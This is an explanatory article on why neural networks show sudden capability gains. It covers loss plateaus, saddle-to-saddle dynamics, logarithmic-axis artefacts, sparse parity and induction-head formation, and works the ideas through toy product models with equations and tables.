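# Phase transitions and other causes of sudden capability gains in deep learning

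## What counts as a sudden capability gain

In deep learning, a capability gain is sudden if a neural network's performance on a task rises over a much shorter stretch of training than the flat period before it. For example, a network might make no progress for many thousands of updates and then master the task in a few hundred. Researchers find such jumps in both toy networks and large language models, and they have proposed different causes: the geometry of the loss, random noise in training, competition between two solutions inside one network, or a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers.

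### Loss, gradient descent and the shape of a learning curve

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model, it measures how little probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each training step, a program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight alone moved, and then shifts all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. To save computation, the program usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step has some random error, called gradient noise.

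In plain gradient descent, the size of each step is proportional to the size of the gradient, so the weights barely move where the loss surface is nearly flat, even if a much better solution is nearby. A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss barely changes.

To track how a network changes during training, researchers save copies of its weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and test each one afterwards. They test on both the training examples and held-out examples, which the network never trained on. The two results can differ. In grokking, for example, performance on held-out examples rises long after the network has fitted its training data. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can measure how long a jump took. If they save one every 1,000 steps, a jump that took 10 steps looks the same as one that took 900.

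Abrupt learning is a sudden drop in the training loss itself after a plateau. The learning curve is S-shaped: flat, then steep, then flat again. Many other loss curves have no plateau, and the loss falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) gives a clear example of abrupt learning in a shallow transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on small algorithmic tasks, such as computing a moving sum over a list of numbers. The loss stayed at a poor value for a long time and then fell sharply to the optimum. Before the drop, the model tended to repeat the same output, and its attention map, which records how strongly each position in the text draws on every other, had no readable relation to the task. After the drop, the map clearly matched the task.

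The total loss of a large language model usually shows no sudden change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that the average improves smoothly while performance on individual tasks can change abruptly. A smooth total loss is therefore not evidence against sudden gains on individual tasks. However, not every skill is learned suddenly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that a network may learn a skill completely, partially or not at all, and that the skills it does learn have learning curves of quite different shapes.

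A claim that a capability gain is sudden must specify a task, a way of scoring it, and the variable against which the score changes suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, defines an emergence claim as one about a particular sequence of models and a particular measured quantity, and says that the word "emergence" explains nothing by itself.

### Along which axis?

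Training steps are the most direct axis, because the plot follows one network as its weights change continuously from update to update. A jump on this axis means that this network improved suddenly during training.

Sudden gains can also appear when models of different sizes are compared. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which small models score near chance and models above some size score far better. Each point on such a plot is a separate network with its own training run, so the curve doesn't show how any one network changes during training. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) combines model size and training time by describing emergence as a curve against training compute, which grows with both. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) treats training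 time, amount of data and model size as separate quantities, any of which can bring on a new skill as it increases.

A sudden gain during training can also produce a sudden gain across model sizes. Suppose a small network would leave its plateau at step 200,000 and a larger one at step 100,000, but both runs stop at step 150,000. The larger network scores well and the small one scores at chance, although the small one would have gained the same ability with more training. A jump across sizes may also have other causes, such as the small network being too small to represent the solution, so it is weak evidence about what happens within any one run.

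On the remaining axis, the weights stay fixed and only the prompt, the tools or the surrounding software changes. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much such changes can raise scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the software kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long histories instead of discarding the oldest part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the later GPT-6 Astra has best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in two harnesses (a harness is the program that presents the games to the model and carries its memory). At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, the scores are further apart, at 17.5% and 98.0%. The weights are the same in both harnesses, so training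 dynamics can explain how the model acquired the ability but not why the scores differ.

### Three uses of "phase transition"

Much of the literature calls sudden gains phase transitions, after events like the freezing of water. The phrase has at least three meanings, and evidence that a gain is a phase transition in one sense doesn't show that it is one in the others.

"Phase transition" is usually a loose term for a steep curve. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* explicitly uses it interchangeably with "emergence" and "phase change". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in a study of how language models acquire syntax. Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, even if the shift is continuous. Used this way, the term describes a change without specifying its cause.

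A more specific usage refers to leaving a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, like the top of a mountain pass. Near a saddle the gradient is small, so the weights change slowly and the loss curve plateaus. Once the weights have drifted far enough in a direction where the loss falls, they leave quickly. In some simple networks, training passes near one saddle after another, and the loss falls in steps. This usage specifies a mechanism, so it doesn't apply to a steep curve with a different cause.

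The third usage comes from Bayesian statistics and involves no training run. Imagine every possible setting of the weights at once, each with a probability that reflects how well it accounts for *n* examples and how plausible it was beforehand. This distribution is the posterior. A Bayesian phase transition is a switch in which region of parameter space holds most of the posterior probability as *n*, or another control quantity, changes. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, give the reason such switches occur. To a good approximation, the region that wins is the one with the lowest value of

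*nL* + *λ* log *n* + *c*,

where *L* is the loss at the region's best point, *λ* measures how complex the solutions there are, and *c* is roughly constant. With few examples the complexity term can decide the matter and a simple, inaccurate region wins. Since *n* grows faster than log *n*, a more accurate and more complex region eventually overtakes it.

Here *n* is the number of examples, not the number of gradient descent steps. The same work calls the drops seen during training "dynamical transitions". It notes that Bayesian transitions have an exact mathematical definition, while the formal status of dynamical ones remains unclear, and it hypothesizes that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one. A sharp drop in a training curve doesn't establish that link, which needs separate evidence.

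### What a logarithmic axis does to a slow change

Plots of training often use a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. This can make a slow change look sudden.

A transition might start at step 10,000 and end at step 30,000 of a 100,000-step run, on a plot that starts at step 1. That interval is realistic. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learns many human chess concepts in the same interval, according to course notes from the Bau Lab.

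| Part of the run | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Flat period, steps 1 to 10,000 | 10% | 80% |
| Rise, steps 10,000 to 30,000 | 20% | about 10% |
| Remainder, steps 30,000 to 100,000 | 70% | about 10% |

The rise took twice as long as the flat period before it, so it is not a sudden gain by the definition above. It looks sudden on the plot because the logarithmic axis makes the flat period look long and the rise look steep.

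A linear axis only partly solves the problem, because how sudden the rise looks still depends on when the experimenter stopped the run. If the same run continues to a million steps, the rise takes up only 2% of the plot's width and looks like a cliff again, this time at the far left. Comparing the length of the rise with the length of the flat period before it avoids both problems, because neither length depends on how the plot is drawn.

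That comparison makes some famous cases less clear-cut. Induction heads are components of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence by looking back to its earlier occurrence. Barez and colleagues, summarising the original experiments, say they form roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training (a token is a word or a piece of one). That window is short relative to a long run, but about as long as all the training before it. By these figures, the best-known phase transition in language models is a borderline case, although much of the change may happen in a shorter stretch inside the window.

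The same objection applies to plots against model size. Stanford's *Emergent abilities* (2026), a set of lecture slides, starts from a loss that improves smoothly with size and derives an accuracy of the form exp(−*A*e^(−*αx*)), where *x* is the logarithm of the number of parameters and *A* and *α* are constants. With suitable constants the curve looks like a step, even though the loss has no jump. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that one of his examples still spikes on a linear axis, between 7 and 13 billion parameters. But those are neighbouring models, one nearly twice the size of the other, so the plot can't show how steep the rise is between them. Wei more or less grants this. His stronger point is that the rise can't be predicted from the flat points before it, however gradual it might look with more models. That seems right, though it is a claim about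 predictability more than about speed.

### The account and its two readings

The most common explanation of sudden gains during training is valley-finding and amplification. Training first finds a direction in which the loss can fall, which may take a long time because the gradient towards it is small. Moving in that direction then makes the gradient larger, so progress speeds up and the loss drops quickly.

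No single paper defines this account, and people who accept it can mean different things by it. In the narrow sense, parameters strengthen one another's gradients near a saddle. For example, an attention head is useful only if several weight matrices fit together. While all of them are far from their targets, improving one barely lowers the loss, but it increases how much improving the others would lower it. The broad sense includes any self-reinforcing growth during training, whether or not there is a saddle nearby. One example is a model that learns by trial and error and gets more chances to learn each time it succeeds.

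Does the narrow reading cover every sudden gain, or does only the broad one? And would the broad one still be testable?

The broad reading risks merely redescribing the curve it was supposed to explain. If a score stays flat for a while and then climbs ever faster, a higher score necessarily goes with faster growth during that climb, so someone determined to see self-reinforcement can find it in every S-shaped curve. To avoid this, defenders of the broad reading have to name the growing quantity independently of the score, measure it during the plateau, and predict what an intervention will do (for instance, that giving this quantity a head start will shorten the plateau). Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that any theory of training should forecast outcomes and guide interventions. They add that a curve fitted to past runs can forecast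 well and still explain nothing.

### Six questions for any proposed mechanism

1. Does the training loss drop, or only the held-out loss? If the training loss was already low when the ability appeared, a difficulty in fitting the training data can't be what held the network up. Something must have favoured one way of fitting the data over another.

2. Does something inside the network grow steadily beforehand? Such growth is hidden progress: steady change that the loss or accuracy does not yet show. In the moving-sum experiments of *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, the attention pattern moved gradually towards its final form before the loss fell. Growth of this kind fits amplification well. A network that had to wait for a lucky random kick need not show any.

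3. Does more gradient noise shorten or lengthen the wait? If the weights must cross a barrier, more noise should get them over it sooner. If they must accumulate a faint but consistent signal, more noise may drown it. The sign of the effect can separate explanations that predict identical loss curves.

4. Does the jump survive a continuous metric and a linear time axis? *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) argues that many jumps across model size come from all-or-nothing scoring and vanish under a measure that gives partial credit. Barez and colleagues accept this for some cases but not for all, because sharp changes also turn up in continuous measures within single training runs.

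5. Do the weights have to change? If a better prompt or harness brings out the ability in the same checkpoint, the weights already supported it. The training history then has to account for an earlier and possibly quite gradual acquisition.

6. What would have given warning? An explanation that names a growing internal quantity should also supply something to monitor. So far the evidence that this works in practice is thin. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the demonstrations are retrospective: researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then go back through the saved checkpoints to find it growing. Whether anyone could have picked out the right quantity beforehand is a harder test, and few have tried it.

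## Valley-finding and amplification, step by step

The mechanism needs only two weights. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*, and training should bring the product *ab* to a target value *s*. The loss is

*L* = (*s* − *ab*)² / 2.

This tiny model is also part of a larger one. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. With uncorrelated inputs and a suitable starting point, a network with one hidden layer separates into independent pairs of numbers like *a* and *b*. Each pair learns one pattern linking inputs to outputs, and *s* is the strength of that pattern. A single matrix can compute anything a deep linear network can, but the extra layers change how the network learns, so *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) still uses such networks as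 a solvable model of how depth affects training.

### Two weights that depend on each other

Gradient descent with very small steps moves the two weights at the speeds

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*) and d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*),

where *t* is training time. Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight. If both are small, both move slowly, even though the model is far from its target. With only one weight to learn, the loss would be (*s* − *a*)²/2 and the speed would be *s* − *a*, which is greatest at the start, so there would be no plateau.

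If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product *u* = *ab* follows the equation

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

While *u* is far below *s*, it grows exponentially, by the same percentage in each unit of time. As *u* gets close to *s*, the factor (*s* − *u*) shrinks and growth stops. Solving the equation gives the time to go from a starting value *u*₀ to any later value *u*:

*t* = (1/2*s*) ln[ *u*(*s* − *u*₀) / (*u*₀(*s* − *u*)) ].

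With *s* = 1 and both weights starting at 0.01, so that *u*₀ = 0.0001, training goes as follows.

| Time | Product *u* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.002 |

In the first two units of time, *u* grows more than fiftyfold while the loss falls by about 1%, which is the simplest form of hidden progress. A plot of the logarithm of *u* is an almost straight line from the first step, with no noticeable change when the loss begins to drop.

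The product reaches the halfway point, *u* = 0.5, at *t* = 4.6. If it starts ten thousand times smaller, at 0.00000001, it gets there at *t* = 9.2. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.2 units of time in both cases. A smaller start therefore lengthens the wait, but only logarithmically, and doesn't change how long the rise takes.

The two-weight model is therefore a rather weak explanation of sudden gains. If the product *u* starts at 10⁻⁴, it takes 3.5 units of time to reach 10% and another 2.2 to reach 90%, so the rise is not much shorter than the flat period. Starting at 10⁻⁸ lengthens the flat period to 8.1 units and leaves the rise at 2.2. For the flat period to last ten times as long as the rise, *u* would have to start at about 10⁻²⁰.

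The point *a* = *b* = 0 is a saddle. The loss falls if the two weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs. The valley is the direction in which the weights are equal. Suppose *a* starts at 0.01 and *b* at −0.008. Their average is 0.001 and half their difference is 0.009, so the starting point lies mostly along the direction in which the loss rises. Near the saddle, the average grows exponentially while the difference shrinks exponentially. The product becomes positive at about *t* = 1.1 and reaches the halfway point at about *t* = 6.9.

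In this model, the same equation governs both finding the valley and amplification from the first step, so it is slightly misleading to describe them as consecutive stages. The part of the weights that points along the valley grows the whole time, and the loss stays on a plateau while that part is too small to affect it. The exception is a start with *a* exactly equal to −*b*, where the weights move to the saddle and stay there.

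Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on starting points that don't satisfy its assumptions. They trained a linear network and a nonlinear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with a list of 1,000 features. The S-shaped formula fitted both reasonably well, although they warned that the nonlinear network's fit probably depends on the problem. The formula also implies that the wait is inversely proportional to *s*, so a network learns strong patterns before weak ones. With several patterns of different strengths, training can pass one saddle after another.

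### A third factor

Adding one more weight changes the picture a lot. Let the loss be (1 − *abc*)²/2 and start all three weights at the same value *w*. Each weight's speed is now proportional to the product of the other two:

d*w*/d*t* = *w*²(1 − *w*³).

With two factors, a small weight grows at a constant percentage rate. With three, the percentage rate is proportional to *w*, so a weight of 0.01 grows by 1% per unit of time. Doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 50 units of time, and the next two doublings take 25 and 12.5. If each weight starts at 0.01, the product reaches the halfway point at about *t* = 99, compared with 4.6 for two factors. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.0 units, slightly less than with two factors.

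| Each weight starts at 0.01 | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Three factors | 98 | 2.0 |

This is a sudden gain by any reasonable standard. A fourth factor would stretch the wait to about 5,000.

The difference comes from the shape of the loss surface near zero. With two factors, the surface curves downwards along the valley, so the weights grow exponentially from the start. With three, the surface has no curvature at zero. The loss nearby is roughly 1/2 − *abc*, which hardly changes until all three weights are well away from zero.

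Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, derived the general version. For *N* factors, and apart from a constant that sets the unit of time, the product *σ* follows

d*σ*/d*t* = *σ*^(2 − 2/*N*) (*σ\** − *σ*),

where *σ\** is the target. At *N* = 2 the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. At *N* = 3 it is 4/3, and as *N* increases it approaches 2. They studied how small the starting weights must be for a network to learn its patterns clearly one after another, and found that the largest change comes between two factors and three: with two the weights must be exponentially small, and with three or more a polynomially small start is enough. Depth, in other words, makes staged learning possible from much more ordinary starting points.

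The long wait still depends on small initial weights. If the three weights begin at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the halfway point comes at about *t* = 9. Real networks don't start with all their weights near zero, so the two-number and three-number models don't explain where the small quantity comes from in real networks.

### From numbers to vectors

In a real network it can come from the number of dimensions. Replace the target number with a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, the product of one entry from a vector *a* and one from a vector *b*. Such a matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. The model tries to reproduce it with two learned vectors, *x* and *y*. Gradient descent on the squared error moves them as follows:

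d*x*/d*t* = (*b*·*y*)*a* − (*y*·*y*)*x* and d*y*/d*t* = (*a*·*x*)*b* − (*x*·*x*)*y*.

The first term in each equation pushes the learned vector towards its target, in proportion to how well the other vector already matches its own target. The second term shrinks the learned vector.

The vectors *x* and *y* start at random. In 100 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with any given direction, so about 1% of its squared length lies along that direction. The overlap of the learned matrix with the target is the product of two such cosines, or about 0.01. In 10,000 dimensions, the overlap is about 0.0001. It is this small even when the learned vectors are as long as the target vectors.

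Training first shrinks the random parts of *x* and *y*, which contribute only error, so the loss falls quickly at the start. The decay is close to exponential while the vectors keep roughly their original length, and it slows as they shrink, because the length of each vector sets the decay rate of the other. The loss then plateaus near the value it would have if the model's output were zero.

Meanwhile, the correct parts grow linearly at first, because the push on *x* depends on *b*·*y*, which has hardly changed. Once *b*·*y* has grown noticeably, each vector's progress speeds up the other's, and growth becomes exponential at a rate set by the lengths of *a* and *b*. The shrinking term also acts on the correct parts, so they can't grow freely until the random parts have mostly gone. Growth levels off as the learned matrix gets close to the target. Over the whole run, the loss falls quickly,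 plateaus, and then suddenly falls again.

The vector model suggests that multi-component tasks, meaning structures such as attention heads that work only if several parts fit together, should tend to produce S-curves. The extra initial fall may explain why many real loss curves start with a steep drop before their first plateau. If so, the network is getting rid of random output during that drop and learning nothing specific to the task.

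The plateau depends on the rank of the target. A matrix of rank *k* is a sum of *k* products like the one above, and the model learns *k* pairs of vectors. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, a target of rank 10 gives much the same loss curve as a target of rank 1. A target of rank 100, the maximum, gives no plateau. The loss falls exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, following a power law.

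The explanation for the full-rank case is that 100 random vectors already span the whole 100-dimensional space. Every target direction overlaps substantially with some combination of the learned vectors, so every part of the problem has a useful gradient from the start. The model also learns different directions at different speeds, so many small transitions blend into one smooth curve. This explanation seems right for the full-rank case but fits the intermediate case less well, because it implies that the plateau should get shorter as the rank rises, whereas the rank-10 runs had a longer plateau than the low-rank ones.

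Ranks above 1 also add competition between the learned vectors. Two of them may grow towards the same target vector, and one then has to turn away and learn something else. When this happens, a plot of a vector's match with its target rises, dips and rises again. The rank-1 runs had no such dips, as expected if competition causes them.

### When the signs are wrong

An attention head in a transformer uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. A simplified model of a head leaves out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, and trains four low-rank matrices so that a combination of the products *AB* and *CD* matches a target. The loss is low only if all four matrices are close to their own targets.

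As before, the random parts shrink early in training. In the growth phase, the push on *A* towards its target is multiplied by the overlap between the learned *CD* and the correct *CD*. This overlap can now be negative, in which case the gradient pushes *A* away from its target. Amplification helps only after training has reached a basin, a region where the signs agree. Flipping the signs of two of the matrices leaves the head unchanged, as do certain rotations, so there are many equally good basins and one is probably close by. A simulation with rank-2 matrices shows the expected curve, with a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

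Gradient descent may not need luck to find a basin. Suppose the loss is (1 − *abcd*)²/2, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are plain numbers whose product starts out negative. Gradient descent then shrinks all four toward zero. The one that started closest to zero gets there first, and because the other three are still nonzero, the gradient carries it through zero and its sign changes. The product is now positive, and all four numbers start to grow in magnitude. Gradient descent has corrected the sign without random exploration, and the detour only lengthens the plateau. Matrices can be misaligned in more ways than numbers can, so this is an argument by analogy, but it shows that a plateau before a basin isn't in itself evidence of search.

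### Other optimisers and losses

All of this assumes plain gradient descent and squared error, but practitioners train transformers with neither. The usual optimiser, Adam, scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small step. In the two-weight model, an idealised version of Adam that moved both weights at a constant speed would remove the plateau, because the weights would go from 0.01 to the 10% point in about half the time they then need to reach 90%.

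Researchers have tried the vector model with these variations, but only informally, with a few runs each and mostly without counting outcomes across random seeds. With Adam, the low-rank curves look much the same as before, but the full-rank target's plateau returned in every run one researcher tried. That doesn't fit well with the explanation above, that the full-rank plateau disappears because there is a useful gradient everywhere from the start. The runs with Adam also show more bumps. One guess is that Adam makes different vectors learn at similar speeds and so compete more, but a reader of the results cautioned that the number of bumps may vary a lot from seed to seed.

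Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, seems only to extend the initial decay. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, a rank-2 target produced two plateaus instead of one. At rank 10 the model had trouble reaching the best solution, and at full rank the curve stayed smooth. These checks make it fairly likely that plateaus in low-rank problems don't depend on the choice of optimiser or loss, but they don't establish how long the plateaus should be.

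### Sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea in ordinary neural networks, on a task that seems to offer no partial progress. The input is a list of *n* random bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of *k* particular bits, and the network has to work out which ones. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples.

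A guess with two of the three bits right does no better than chance, and neither does one with all three right bits and an extra wrong one. The accuracy of a guess therefore doesn't show which of its bits are correct. In principle, very few examples are enough, since each one rules out about half of the remaining triples. The difficulty is computational. An algorithm that can only query noisy averages over the data, roughly as gradient descent does, needs on the order of *n*^*k* queries.

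Barak and colleagues trained 18 network configurations on this task, including small standard networks, a transformer and networks with a single neuron, for *n* up to 30 and *k* up to 4. They varied the loss function, the random starting weights and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. Nearly all combinations succeeded within 100,000 steps, by the lenient standard that at least 20% of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy with the best of four learning rates. The transformer and the smallest standard networks needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent proportional to *k*. That is close to the theoretical limit, even though nothing in the networks favoured solutions with few relevant bits. For almost all architectures, the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

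The gradient can be useful even though partial guesses at the subset are worthless, because the network's output isn't a guess at a subset. Consider a single neuron whose weights all equal 1 and which is active when at least half of the input bits are +1. The gradient for the weight of bit *i* depends on the average of the label times bit *i* over the examples that activate the neuron. If bit *i* is relevant, it cancels out of the label and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product has *k* + 1 bits. Whether the neuron is active correlates more strongly with products of few bits than with products of many, so the relevant weights get a larger gradient.

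The difference in correlation is called the Fourier gap. A function has a Fourier gap of *γ* at the hidden set if its correlation with any *k* − 1 of the relevant bits exceeds, in absolute value, its correlation with all *k* plus one extra bit by at least *γ*. For the neuron above, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* gives a gap of about *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), and estimating it reliably takes on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples.

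For 51 bits of which 4 are relevant, the exact formula gives a gradient of about 0.0011 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. The relevant gradients are some fifteen times larger, but a single batch of 32 examples is too noisy to show this, because the random error in each entry is about 0.12, a hundred times their size. If the weights stayed fixed, it would take roughly 380,000 examples to bring the error down to the size of the relevant gradients. With a batch on the order of *n*^*k*, the correct bits stand out after a single training step. The gradient contains information about the correct bits from the start, and most of the plateau is the time it takes to accumulate that information.

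The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. It requires an even *k*, starting weights of exactly +1 or −1, and the very large batches just mentioned, whereas the experiments succeeded with ordinary random weights and even with one example at a time. Barak and colleagues also observed that the Fourier gap tends to grow during training, which their theory doesn't explain. That growth would count as amplification, so for ordinary networks, theory explains valley-finding better than it explains amplification.

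They proved both for an idealised network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the input into *k* blocks of *n*′ bits, with one relevant bit in each block, computes a weighted sum within each block, and multiplies the *k* sums together. Averaged over all inputs, every irrelevant weight has a gradient of zero, and the gradient of each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, as in the product model with *k* factors.

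All the weights start at 1. The relevant weights grow at the rate *w*^(*k*−1), while the irrelevant ones stay where they are. Accuracy remains near chance until each relevant weight is comparable to the combined effect of the *n*′ − 1 others in its block, which happens when *w* is around √*n*′, after almost all of the training time has passed. With four blocks of 100 bits, the relevant weights take three quarters of the total training time to grow from 1 to 2, and they reach 10, where accuracy starts to rise, with about 1% of the time left. Barak and colleagues prove more generally that, for *k* of at least 3, the share of training that comes after the error first drops below 49% is at most of the order of *n*′^(1 − *k*/2).

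On this plateau, unlike the one in the two-weight model, the weights don't start near a saddle, and the gradient on the relevant weights isn't small. Those weights move from the start, but accuracy stays flat because irrelevant terms drown out the correct one. The narrow reading of valley-finding and amplification requires both a saddle and parameters that strengthen one another's gradients, and only the second is present here. The narrow reading would be more useful if it dropped the saddle requirement.

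### Blind search and slow growth

"Finding" can mean two things. In a blind search, the parameters drift without useful signal until they happen on the right direction. In slow growth, the right direction has a small advantage from the start, and training increases it steadily until it becomes visible. Both produce a plateau in the loss followed by a drop, so they can't be told apart from the loss curve alone.

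Blind search and slow growth differ in whether a run makes progress during the plateau. In a blind search, a run that has failed for 10,000 steps is no closer to success than a new one, so restarting it loses no progress. Running many copies in parallel shortens the expected wait for the first success. With slow growth, restarting discards progress, and parallel copies hardly help because every copy has to go through the same accumulation.

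Barak and colleagues set out to test whether gradient descent "stumbles in the dark", and several of their observations count against it. The most convincing comes from a million training runs with different random starts. A memoryless search would sometimes get lucky early: about 7% of runs should finish in under a tenth of the median time. None of the million runs finished anywhere near the start. They also repeated training from the same starting weights with different random batches, and the loss curves were very similar. The starting weights largely determined how long the wait would be, and the random choice of examples mattered much less. (What gradient noise does in other settings is a separate question.)

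Varying the network's width also tested the blind-search explanation. Under blind search, the extra neurons in a wider network should act like more searches running in parallel. On a task with 40 bits, 3 of them relevant, adding width shortened the learning time at first but then stopped helping.

The scaling of the learning time rules out a random search through all possible weight settings, which would take time exponential in *n*. But the observed times alone are also compatible with a search that tries subsets of *k* bits one by one, which would take about *n*^*k* attempts. The evidence against such a search is that the exponent increases on larger problems, which wouldn't happen if the network were just going through subsets. This increase also means that the power law holds only for small problems.

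Direct measurements agree with slow growth. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value, and it rose steadily while loss and accuracy were flat. Because weights also move when there is nothing to learn, the researchers trained a second network on pure noise and found that the measure differed between the two cases. In the disjoint-PolyNet, the plateau appears even with exact gradients and no randomness during training, so a long plateau doesn't require chance during training.

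The case for slow growth is strong for sparse parity. But sparse parity is a single synthetic task, and a favourable one, because the mathematics guarantees a small signal at the start. Barak and colleagues themselves raise the open question of whether learning grammar or arithmetic poses similar problems for language models.

### Where a circuit gets its first weak version

The same disagreement arises over circuits in transformers. An induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The induction head uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token. Each head is useful only in combination with the other, so if neither exists, there seems to be nothing to push gradient descent toward building either one.

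One head may be useful by itself for some other purpose, and the second may develop later and make use of it, as a light-sensitive membrane might precede the lens of an eye in evolution. This can't be the whole explanation, because small transformers also form induction heads when the training text consists of random tokens with one repeated stretch. In such text the previous token carries no information about the next one, so a head that records the previous token lowers the loss only if the induction head is there too. The circuit forms anyway, and the loss drops suddenly when it does.

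That leaves two hypotheses. Under the random-walk hypothesis, the weights drift until they happen to contain half-formed versions of both heads that work together a little, and gradient descent then completes the circuit. Under the lottery-ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialised network already contains many faint partial circuits, and training strengthens those that lower the loss. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens attends a little to the previous one, which could slightly help an induction head.

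The lottery-ticket hypothesis is more plausible than an undirected walk. A working induction circuit occupies a tiny part of weight space, so an undirected walk would be very unlikely to reach it in a realistic number of steps. The product model also supports the hypothesis, because two components have no effect on each other's gradients only if both are exactly zero, and random weights never are. With thousands of dimensions, the initial overlap is very small, but it is enough for the components to amplify each other.

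The two hypotheses are hard to separate by experiment because both involve accelerating growth once weak versions of the parts are in place. They differ only about how those weak versions arose, and a lucky pattern present at initialisation looks much the same as one that arose by chance in the first 200 training steps. The best test is probably the one used for parity, in which researchers keep the starting weights fixed, change the order of the data, and check whether the sudden gain comes at the same time. If a faint form of the circuit was there from the start, the timing should not change, as was the case for parity.

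The debate about grokking involves a different random walk, at the end of training rather than the beginning. *Progress measures for grokking* (2023) attributes to Millidge the suggestion that, after fitting its training data, a network may wander among equally good solutions until it reaches one that also works on new data. The paper instead found continuous progress towards the general solution in a small transformer trained on modular addition, and noted the similarity to the results on parity.

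### Is the account complete?

One open question for the multi-component explanation is whether a task can have several interdependent low-rank components and still produce no S-curve. Sparse parity provides at least a partial example. When Barak and colleagues used wide networks whose neurons compute a power of their input instead of the more common activation function, the error fell in a straight line from the start, with no plateau, even though the task still required combining several bits. So interdependence in the task isn't sufficient for a sudden gain, and the architecture also matters.

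In toy models, some S-curves clearly don't come from multi-component tasks. One example is a single weight *w* passed through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), with the output trained towards 1 using squared error. If *w* starts at −10, where the function is almost flat, the gradient is tiny. The output takes about 22,000 units of time to reach 10% and then only about 90 more to reach 90%. The model has only one component, so interaction between components can't explain the curve. Growth is still self-reinforcing, because each increase in *w* makes its own gradient larger, so this curve fits the broad reading and not the narrow one. The curve also depends on the choice of loss, since with cross-entropy *w* would move at nearly full speed from the start. Toy models can't settle whether large networks contain S-curves of this kind, or others with no self-reinforcement at all.

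## Training as a sequence of plateaus and drops

The two-weight model has one target value, so its loss has one plateau and one drop. A network with several patterns to learn can leave one saddle and then slow down near another, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss falls in steps, and on each plateau the network has learned some of the patterns but not the next one.

### Strong patterns first

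In the deep linear networks of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, the patterns come from a singular value decomposition of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Each pattern is called a mode, and its singular value is the strength *s*. One mode might link all the animals in a dataset to the features they share, while a weaker one links the birds to feathers and wings.

Each mode follows the S-curve of the two-weight model, and weaker modes take longer. For three modes whose products all start at *u*₀, the formula for that curve gives these times for the rise from 10% to 90%:

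| Strength *s* | Rise if *u*₀ = 10⁻⁴ | Rise if *u*₀ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 to 5.7 | 8.1 to 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 to 10.7 | 15.5 to 19.9 |
| 0.25 | 11.3 to 20.0 | 29.7 to 38.5 |

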